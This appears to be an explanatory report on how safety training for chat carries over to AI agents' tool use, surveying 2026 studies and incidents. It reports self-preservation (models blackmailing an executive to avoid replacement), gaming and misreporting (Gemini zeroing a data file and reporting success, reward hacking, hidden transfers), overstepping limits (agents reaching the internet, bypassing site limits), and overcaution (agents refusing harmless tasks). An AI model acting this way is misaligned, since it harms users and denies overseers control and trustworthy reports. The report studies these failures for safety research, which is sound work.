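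Very long tasks are difficult even with automatic scoring. A complete KLong task can take more than 12 hours, so a single training step with 2,880 attempts would take about 35,000 hours of running time. Liu and colleagues considered training on complete runs infeasible, so they stopped each attempt at a time limit, had a language model grade the work done so far, and raised the limit in stages. This improved the agent's score by 6.67 percentage points. Each grade also covered fewer steps in the earlier stages.

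## Whether safe behaviour learned in chat carries over to actions

A program can check whether an agent's code passes its tests, but it can't as easily check whether the agent should have declined the task or left a particular record alone. Developers have mostly taught models to decline harmful requests in chat, where a rater can compare two replies in a minute or two. If that behaviour carried over to tool calls, people would need to review far fewer long trajectories for safety.

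Safe behaviour learned in chat may carry over to actions, because the same weights produce a model's replies and its tool calls, and readiness to refuse is one of the general traits that spread from rated prompts to others. The model also writes a tool call much as it writes text, producing the tool's name and settings token by token. But ordinary chat comparisons contain no tool calls, so they provide no direct evidence about how likely a harmful call should be. A model with tools can also write a refusal and still make the harmful call.

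### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this combination. They tested six frontier models from February 2026 in six settings, including a pharmaceutical company, a school and a law practice. In each setting, the model had four or five mock tools that returned invented records. Each setting had seven scenarios with requests that the rules forbade and two with legitimate requests for comparison.

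The researchers also varied the system prompt. A neutral version contained instructions to use the tools to help. A safety version added instructions to check whether an action was authorised, and to explain a refusal instead of calling a tool. Another version encouraged the model to call tools freely. With repetitions and other variations, this produced 17,420 usable cases, 13,533 of which involved forbidden requests. A program classified each tool call as forbidden or not, and pattern matching detected refusals in the final reply.

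Cartagena and Teixeira found that in 219 of roughly 4,500 forbidden requests that came with the safety instructions, or about 5%, the model refused in text but also made a forbidden call. All six models did this at least occasionally. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of these cases and two in the rest.

Forbidden calls without a refusal were much more common. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call when given a forbidden request.

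| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Even with safety instructions, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 27% of cases. It refused in text in about a quarter of those cases, and in most of the others its reply passed on personal information from the records. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times but made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79%). Anyone who monitored only its replies would have counted all 211 as safe. With the same prompt, Claude made a forbidden call in 7% of the cases where it refused in text.

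Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. The program scored only the final reply, after all the tool calls, so a model could have opened a record, read it and then declined to pass it on. In most of the settings, any call to a tool that read sensitive data counted as forbidden, even if the model was checking whether the request was legitimate. Cartagena and Teixeira respond that the call itself is the violation, because a real query reaches the database as soon as it runs.

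The differences between models are also hard to interpret. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of the neutral cases. Among cases with at least one call, all six models did about equally badly, avoiding forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about them. But making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation, since for unknown reasons it called fewer tools when the prompt encouraged it to call more.

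### The same request with and without tools

Every model in *Mind the GAP* had tools, so the study does not show how the same models would have answered in plain chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat with tool use in *Behavior Beyond Text*, testing five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions for a model with tools. A program flagged tool calls as unsafe if, for example, they asked for protected data or left out a required approval.

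The table covers only harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and shows how often the model made an unsafe call on the matching request once it had tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat, all prompts | The same, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
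| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, then made an unsafe call on about 150 of the requests it had refused. Llama refused almost exactly as often in chat but made less than half as many unsafe calls. A model's refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor guide to how it will act. Extra pressure in the prompt raised the figure for only two of the five models.

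Some of the gap may come from the wording of the requests rather than access to tools, because the chat requests did not mention tools while the other versions asked the model to use specific ones. The prompts were also written for the test, the models were much smaller than today's leading systems, and Gupta and colleagues recorded the tool calls without running them.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to make bank transfers, using the same wording with and without a transfer tool. A rule limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums to get round the limit. Without the tool, Llama never broke the rule in its replies. With it, Llama attempted or made a forbidden transfer in 63% of the plainest cases and 85% of the ambiguous ones. Mistral broke no rules in the plainest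 cases but broke them in 76% of the ambiguous ones. In one example, a model declined in chat to move $2,000, but when it had the tool, it announced two separate transfers and sent $1,000 twice.

Nobody in these scenarios tried to trick the model, and it was shown the rule each time. The comparison still favours chat somewhat, because a chatbot that can't send money gives up nothing by declining, whereas the agent could finish its assigned task. Mistral also broke the rule in up to 18% of its chat replies, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models.

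### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also averaged each model's internal activity just before it replied to harmful chat requests, did the same for harmless ones, and used the difference to measure a refusal signal. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available. The signal also helped predict unsafe tool calls. When one prompt led to an unsafe call and another did not, the signal was weaker on the unsafe one 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

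The weak signal does not fully explain the unsafe calls. When the researchers reset it to its level in chat, 13 to 34% of unsafe calls disappeared in four models, and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model made no call at all. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. Strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed most useful tool use or made the output incoherent.

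In these models, the signal mainly affects whether a model acts and has little effect on how. This is roughly what one would expect from training on refusals, because a refusal is a decision about the whole request. Safe tool use often means doing the task with narrower settings or after asking for approval.

### Refusal training that reached tool calls

The models in these tests had already finished their training, so the tests cannot show what a given set of refusals contributed. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) added refusals themselves. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a single tool that fetched a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page. The models fetched the page for between 8% and 90% of the harmful requests, and for at least 95% of matching requests that only asked for a summary of the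 page.

In 34% of cases where a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. It could not yet have read the page, so it cannot have refused because of what it found, an innocent explanation that remains possible in *Mind the GAP*.

Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 80 other harmful requests paired with written refusals, and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. None of these examples contained a tool call. Even so, the fetch rate for harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three models still fetched the page for at least 95% of the harmless requests.

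The other four models gave no clear result. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls also fell, to 81%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B kept repeating fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once, with one recipe, so another run might have given different results. The tool could only read pages, and refusing to fetch a page may not resemble refusing to delete a file or send a payment.

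A model can also withhold a tool call and still respond harmfully, just as it can refuse in text and still make the call. Before this training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it often answered from memory, and 67% of its responses overall were harmful.

### When nobody asks for anything harmful

This refusal training depends on someone making a request that the model can recognise as harmful. In scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, nobody made such a request. A model played an email assistant at a fictional company, and its system prompt gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American interests. While reading the company's mail, it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model later that day with a system that had different goals.

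Sixteen models from several developers faced this situation, and most sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Anthropic calls such behaviour *agentic misalignment*, meaning that a model chooses a harmful action on its own to protect itself or its goal.

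The researchers designed the scenario to force a stark choice. Other emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. When the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, it did not resort to blackmail. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. The rates therefore measure how models behaved when the scenario ruled out better options, not how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

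### Three explanations for Claude's behaviour

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, described Anthropic's attempt to find the cause. When the company trained Claude 4, nearly all of its data for teaching helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was ordinary RLHF data from chat, with no use of tools by an agent. They considered three explanations:

- The training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded actions like blackmail.
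- The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training for coding and similar skills.
- The safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the gap in coverage was largely responsible. On this account, the model read the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI often go. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a related scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude. The different name seems to have weakened the connection to the character that safety training had shaped.

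If the bad behaviour comes from pretraining, changing what the model learned in pretraining should help. Before the model's chat training, the team trained it further on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. Misalignment fell, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which combined stories with documents about Claude's *constitution* (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

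The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, which should have undone them if it had been rewarding misconduct. Even a comparison model that had not received the extra documents became better behaved as this training went on.

This makes the gap in coverage a plausible explanation but does not fully exclude the alternatives. The team ran this reinforcement learning only on tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about side effects of training for other skills. Good examples could also counteract a habit that came from somewhere else, so their success does not prove that the gap caused the problem.

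### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

Adding examples of the missing behaviour to training had only a limited effect in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not do so. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these and tested it on three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed the right choice in a very similar situation.

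They also tried choosing the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this did even worse. The team believes that this model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations, although it had been good enough for training a chatbot.

The replies improved when the team gave the model extra instructions as it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. The team removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. The choices in the transcripts stayed the same, but the replies discussed the ethics of the situation more often. "Reasoning" here means the explanation that a user can read, since the model's private reasoning was switched off in these data sets.

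| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas in which the AI makes the right choice | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chat advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

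The advice examples in the last row resemble the test scenarios least. In them, a user describes a difficult decision, often one where breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant helps them think it through. The dilemma is the user's, and the assistant has no tools and takes no action. This small set worked as well as one 28 times its size that closely imitated the test scenarios.

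How well the added data worked depended on the quality of the advice in it. A Claude model drafted each request and reply, then rewrote the reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the team skipped that rewrite, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. The users' requests were also revised, and when the team skipped that step instead, the rate was 2%.

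After training on ordinary chat data, Claude 4 would still blackmail an executive, but a different kind of chat data almost eliminated such behaviour in the tests. The lack of tools in the training data therefore cannot be the whole problem. One possible reason is that good advice, unlike a stock refusal, has to explain why one action is better than another, and that explanation applies equally when the model itself has to act. The results fit this account, but Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to fully understand why their methods work.

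Training on imitations of the test also makes the test less informative. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such imitations, its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best overall on an older, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

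### Tools that the model never needed

Kutasov and colleagues also made a much simpler change, to reinforcement learning. Their existing tasks were chats in which a user makes a harmful request. They kept the user's message the same but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were not useful for the request, and a person was still talking to the model.

When the team mixed these altered tasks with the originals, the model's behaviour in the three test scenarios improved faster during training. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the improvement "small but significant" in its results section, although its introduction says that training of this kind reduced misalignment substantially. The team changed the system prompts along with the tools, so the effect of the tool descriptions alone is unknown. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to treat the presence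 of tools as a sign of a different kind of situation, and that varied training weakens this association.

Anthropic produced all of these results by testing its own models. Most of the experiments used fine-tuning on demonstrations because it is quicker to repeat than reinforcement learning, though the team reports similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. A Claude model wrote the advice, guided by a document that people had written, and raters did not choose between replies. The experiments therefore show that better safety data can change an agent's actions, but they don't show that human ratings would have produced that data.

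### Preferences between actions

Preference training might work better for agents if it compared actions. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts and another simulates the results of its tool calls. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave room for a harmful mistake. In one, a user asks the agent to increase the dose of a diabetes drug in a patient's record but doesn't specify the amount. Qwen 2.5 7B chose 1,500 mg itself and changed the record.

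Plaut tested 19 open models, and all of them did poorly on safety because they tended to act immediately instead of finding out what they needed to know. The four models he went on to train had already received safety training from their developers, but it evidently had not prepared them for such tasks.

To build the comparisons, Plaut had 27 models attempt every task, which produced 3,888 trajectories. Two AI judges scored each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The judges had a list, written in advance, of what could go wrong in each task, which made risks easier to recognise in a long log. The agent did not see this list. Plaut then used DPO to train the four models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of trajectories whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He tested them on other tasks, with the judge whose scores he had not used for training.

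Training on the safety comparisons made the agents much safer. After it, Qwen responded to the request about the drug by asking the user to confirm the new dose. Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness, which he had expected to undo most of the gain. To measure how much survived, he calculated

share kept = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

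Suppose an agent scores 2.5 for safety after safety training only and 1.0 after helpfulness training only. If it has safety training and then helpfulness training, a final score of 2.5 would mean it kept all of the safety gain, and 1.0 would mean it kept none. The four models kept 84% on average, which would be a score of 2.26 in this example. When Plaut reversed the order, safety training removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. He acknowledges that his helpfulness training may have been weak, which would make the survival of safety less impressive.

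Across all the training methods Plaut tried, safer agents were less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. An agent that refuses everything typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so an agent can easily become safer by doing less. Training for both qualities at once gave a result on the same line. The data included better strategies, such as looking up missing facts before acting, and GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures. But joint training had fewer suitable pairs, so the trade-off may reflect a shortage of data, a weakness of DPO or something more basic.

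This evidence is early because it comes from four small models and a single set of simulated tasks. It shows that preference training can improve actions directly when the judge is given the whole trajectory and told what to look for, but the judges were language models, not human raters.

### Whether permissions belong outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that all such training aims at the wrong target. Harmful text is harmful because of what it contains, so a model can learn to recognise it and not write it. The harm in an action depends on whether the user was entitled to it and had agreed to it. A command to delete account 7731 reads the same whether or not the user has allowed the agent to delete accounts. In their notation, an action a is safe in this respect only if

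auth(a) ⊆ A

where auth(a) is the authority that the action uses and A is the authority that the user granted. They argue that A is missing from the text the model reads, and conclude that no training on inputs and outputs can teach a model to respect it. A separate program that knows A should check every tool call before it runs, and then allow it, narrow it or ask a person.

They add that safety training can make an agent worse. In one study they cite, models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read failed at the first step on 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. They also note that measuring only whether an agent refuses or complies won't detect one that completes a harmless task with more access than it needs, for example by opening a whole account to read one folder.

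The argument is strongest where the model lacks the information it needs. For example, a model can't work out by ethical reasoning who may delete accounts if that is recorded only in the company's access list. A check outside the model also works when training has failed. In one version of the *Mind the GAP* experiment, a program blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced the share of cases in which a model made a forbidden call and revealed personal information by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 points.

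But the text often states what the agent is permitted to do. Yu and colleagues stated the $1,000 limit in the prompt, and Llama broke it anyway. Missing information cannot explain that failure, and training might fix it. A model can also learn what to do when information is missing, as Plaut's agents did when they began to ask for the dose. These results and the fall in misconduct that Kutasov and colleagues report show that training can make actions safer, but operators still need other protection.

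External checks also have gaps. The email assistant in Anthropic's scenario had permission to send emails, so a rule about which tools it could use would not have stopped the blackmail. An agent with permission to update a patient's record would pass a similar check even if it guessed the dose. Cartagena and Teixeira note that a series of tool calls can do harm even when each one is allowed, and they checked only one call at a time. Li and Zhao themselves list two unsolved problems: how to specify A for open-ended tasks and how to avoid blocking legitimate work.

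The effects of the two kinds of protection also multiply. Suppose a check stops 99% of forbidden calls, whichever model makes them. With the safety instructions in *Mind the GAP*, GPT-5.2 attempted such calls in 27% of cases and Claude in 5%, so about 2.7 cases in 1,000 would get past the check with GPT-5.2 and 0.5 with Claude. Li and Zhao treat external checks as a reason to remove safety training from the model, but removing it would lose this further reduction. Their evidence supports removing only the training that makes agents fail at harmless tasks.

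### What newer models still do

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used simulations to search for failures that remain in more recent models. In one, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. At his request, it sent investors a notice about their final payments, although a lawyer had left a note in the files to wait for her approval. When an investor questioned the amount, it drafted an answer that left out a $35,000 transfer to the founder, and it later removed the transfer from the company's records. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes to imply that the payment had been approved.

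Each of the earlier requests looked like ordinary office work, and the model had to connect them with what it had read in the files to see the fraud. The request to alter the minutes came closest to what a chatbot would learn to refuse. In another run, GPT-5.5 did make the connection, but it then went too far the other way and wrote to warn the investors after the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

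In a different scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and the project's leader has overruled the objection. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would appear to work but have no effect, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 concealed a change once. The other ten models never concealed one, but with only 20 runs per model, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 16% for any one of them.

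The researchers warn against ranking models by these numbers, because they looked for scenarios that produce failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, which may have affected its behaviour.

Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the company's tests for agentic misalignment, but in the new scenario it interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Opus 4.6 did so in 13, but both models told the team each time what they had done.

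## What supplies the training signal for agents now

Agents learn many of the skills they might misuse from a training signal that involves no rater. Companies keep their full training recipes secret, but Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that these typically include reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. The reward usually depends on a verifiable result, such as whether the agent's code passes its tests.

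### One coding task, four attempts

Suppose an accounting program crashes when it reads an invoice dated 29 February. To turn this bug into a training task, a developer puts a copy of the code into an *environment*, an isolated computer system where the agent can read files, edit them and run commands. The agent gets a short description of the bug but does not see the tests that will score it. One test gives the program such an invoice and checks that it runs to the end. The others check that everything that worked before still works.

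The policy tries the task four times, each time from a fresh copy. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrected the function that reads dates | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Edited an unrelated file | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Corrected the function but broke the monthly report | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Made the program skip every invoice dated 29 February | 1 | +1 |

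The last column comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The average is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each failure's −0.58, so a rare success changes the policy more than a common one.

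The algorithm then makes the better attempts more probable. In the version that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used, training maximises the average, over all the tokens in the group, of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) · A)

Here A is the advantage of the attempt that contains the token. The ratio ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, and "clip" keeps this ratio between two limits. If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt stops improving the objective once the probability has risen by 20%, and lowering the probability of a token from a failed attempt stops improving it once the probability has fallen by 20%. These limits stop one lucky group from changing the policy too much.

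Because every token in an attempt has the same advantage, training discourages the correct repair in attempt 3 along with the mistake that broke the report. More attempts can correct that, but they can't correct the problem in attempt 4, because skipping the invoices passes the tests every time and so keeps being rewarded. Step-level credit would not help either, because it would correctly assign the reward to the skip. Whoever wrote the test caused this problem by deciding that not crashing was enough to pass.

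### Success as a list of checks

Many useful tasks do not come with tests, but a developer can sometimes list conditions that a good result must meet. Wu and colleagues did this with TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent uses six tools to search for flights, rooms and so on, then writes an itinerary. Some checks cover common sense, such as whether the plan is consistent and avoids invented facts. Others cover the customer's demands, such as the budget and dietary needs. A language model first converts the itinerary into structured data that a program can check, so even this score depends partly on the model's conversion.

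A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never produced a plan that passed every check. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,198 successful trajectories from a much stronger model, which raised its success rate to 19.7%. They then ran GRPO with groups of eight attempts on about 1,000 requests. The success rate rose to 60.9% when only a complete success earned a reward, and to 62.8% when the agent also earned partial credit for the checks it passed.

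Partial credit for individual checks made the agent more specialised. Its average score on seven question-answering benchmarks, where it could search Wikipedia, fell from 41.9% before GRPO to 36.7% after. A coarser reward, which gave credit only for passing every check of one type, produced slightly worse travel plans (58.9%) but a benchmark average of 42.9%. Wu and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and its absence may have made such losses more likely.

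### Judges, principles and products

A program can check few of the important qualities of a research report or a business plan. A developer can instead give an AI judge a rubric and use the total score as the reward. The score is the judge's assessment of how well the work meets the criteria. A rubric for the invoice task might give points for fixing the cause, leaving unrelated code alone and describing the change accurately. A judge that reads the edited code could then mark attempt 4 down, but one that reads only the agent's closing report might not find out about the skipped invoices. People write the criteria and set their weights, or supply comparisons from which a model learns to write the criteria.

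Written principles are broader, because a rule such as "get approval before doing anything irreversible" covers situations that no one listed. An AI judge can also apply it to a whole trajectory. But the judge has to decide whether deleting a temporary file counts as irreversible, and someone has to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. As with Anthropic's principles for chat, people put their judgement into a document instead of rating individual replies, and the quality of the reward depends on how well the judge interprets that document.

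Products also supply training signals. A coding tool can record whether users keep, change or revert an edit. Users are judging work they wanted on their own tasks, and collecting these judgements costs the developer almost nothing. But a user may keep an edit only because reading it would take too long, or revert a good one after changing their mind. Someone who accepts attempt 4 in October 2026 may not learn that invoices are missing until after 29 February 2028. The developer also has to decide what to count, such as whether an edit that survives for a week is a success. The thumbs-up ratings that probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic were a product signal too.

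### What a passing test leaves out

The invoice tests don't check whether the agent had permission for what it did. If the environment contained private customer records, the agent could read them to find a sample invoice and still score 1. It could also delete old log files along the way and still score 1, unless someone had written a test for those files.

The tests also don't measure whether the agent is honest about failure. A failed attempt that ends with "I could not fix this" scores 0, and so does one that falsely claims success. If another attempt in the group passes, GRPO makes the honest ending less probable along with the false one.

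Stopping to ask a question also usually lowers an agent's expected score. In an environment where nobody answers, an agent that stops scores 0, so continuing is better on average even with only a 2% chance of passing. If a developer gave a reward of 0.3 for stopping when a task is impossible, the agent would do better to stop whenever its chance of passing was below 30%. But that chance includes passing by cheating, so an agent that is likely enough to cheat successfully would still do better to continue.

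Programs can cover some of this by comparing files before and after an attempt, or by blocking access to private records and logging each try. TravelPlanner's check for invented facts covers one kind of honesty. But each added reward gives the model something else to exploit. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was raising a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The model had also started addressing code comments to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

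### Whether simulated users teach agents to persist

An agent can learn when to ask for help only if something in its environment responds, so developers have a language model play the user. The model answers the agent's questions and reacts to its messages, and the reward can depend on how the conversation ends as well as on the finished work. This tests whether the agent can get what it needs from another party, but whoever writes the simulated user decides how patient it is, what it knows, and which questions it will answer.

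The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that these decisions are so inconsistent that agents learn to ignore the user and keep going. Some environments have no simulated user at all, so admitting defeat never earns a reward there. A careful developer adds impossible tasks, such as a request to edit a file that does not exist, and rewards the agent for reporting the problem. But if the agent can discover within minutes that each of these tasks is impossible, it learns to give up early or never. It may at first report problems in long tasks too, but training on long tasks that don't reward this will remove the behavior.

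Finally, the many contractors and companies that build environments will not agree on which responses to reward. A good engineer might say that a request is a bad idea, make a small change without asking, or refuse to start until three points are clear. If no general rule fits all the environments, the policy can learn a separate rule for each one it recognises. In the others, it falls back on the behaviour that earns reward almost everywhere, which is to keep working on the task.

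The essay compares this with RLHF, where raters with different tastes may have taught models to write vague replies that nobody minded much. The analogy is appealing, but the author admits to having "no direct evidence" that simulated users are often careless or at odds with one another. The essay does point out that some people constantly catch models cheating while others almost never do. This could be because their work resembles different training environments, or because some people give their agents harder tasks.

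One reader of the essay objected that an intelligent system should look for unusual solutions when the normal ones fail, and that the real problem is what it is willing to try. If so, a better simulated user would help less than a clear limit on permitted actions. Another reader replied that unusual measures make sense only for problems important enough to justify them, and that asking is often better. The author thinks outsiders could settle the general question by reading the environments, and estimates that four to ten people with a fair sample of 10 or 20% of them could probably find the cause within a month or two.

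### A visible reward and a hidden one

What a reward leaves out is hard to measure in real tasks, so Çağatan and Zhao used small grid puzzles in which they could compute it exactly. The agent trained on a visible reward, and the researchers separately recorded a hidden reward that reflected what the puzzle's designer wanted.

In the puzzle Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The hidden reward always includes this penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent earns visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track.

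The researchers trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, using GRPO with a group size of four. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum on both measures and showed no such gap.

| Puzzle and model size | Visible reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
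| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |

Optimising the visible reward opened the gap in both puzzles. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden reward also rose, so the larger models got better at the puzzle while still taking the shortcut. In Boat Race, the larger models stepped back and forth over a single arrow and never completed the lap that would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

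Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models could interpret the grid well enough to find the exploit at once, so they never tried the better route, and GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in at least one attempt. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it, and comparing individual steps did not help.

Their results suggest that the reward itself was more to blame. A much larger model, which they had not trained on the puzzles, completed laps in Boat Race and earned a visible reward of about 24, compared with 22 for the loop. Even if the smaller models had discovered laps, they would have gained almost nothing by switching.

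The agents also had no instructions about what the puzzles were for. When the researchers told another large model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without any training, so stating the goal helps a lot. These are toy problems, and it is still unknown whether the result extends to agents that use real tools.

### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This judgement about their motives does not identify the training that made them behave this way.

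Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four cybersecurity tests. All four tests came from the same outside company, which had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected by mistake. To find out how common this was, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

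One of the four, from January, shows what can happen when an agent cannot stop. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, which left the task with no solution. The model tried to quit eight times, but a configuration error prevented it. It looked for other ways to finish only after that, and entered a third party's system that it believed was part of the exercise. An agent that had learned never to give up would not have tried to quit.

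In October Anthropic reported a larger set of milder cases, from tests and use inside the company. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around a limit on a tool. The company says the effects were minimal.

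In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

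Anthropic describes most of the October cases as *persistence*, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", but that word does not fit all of them. In another test, Haiku was supposed to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. It seems to have misunderstood the website. The false tip seems to have been an example that the model made up for its task, with no restriction to work around.

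### What is known about the cause

Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the earlier incidents. Its evidence concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, as in attempt 4. In spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so it froze changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

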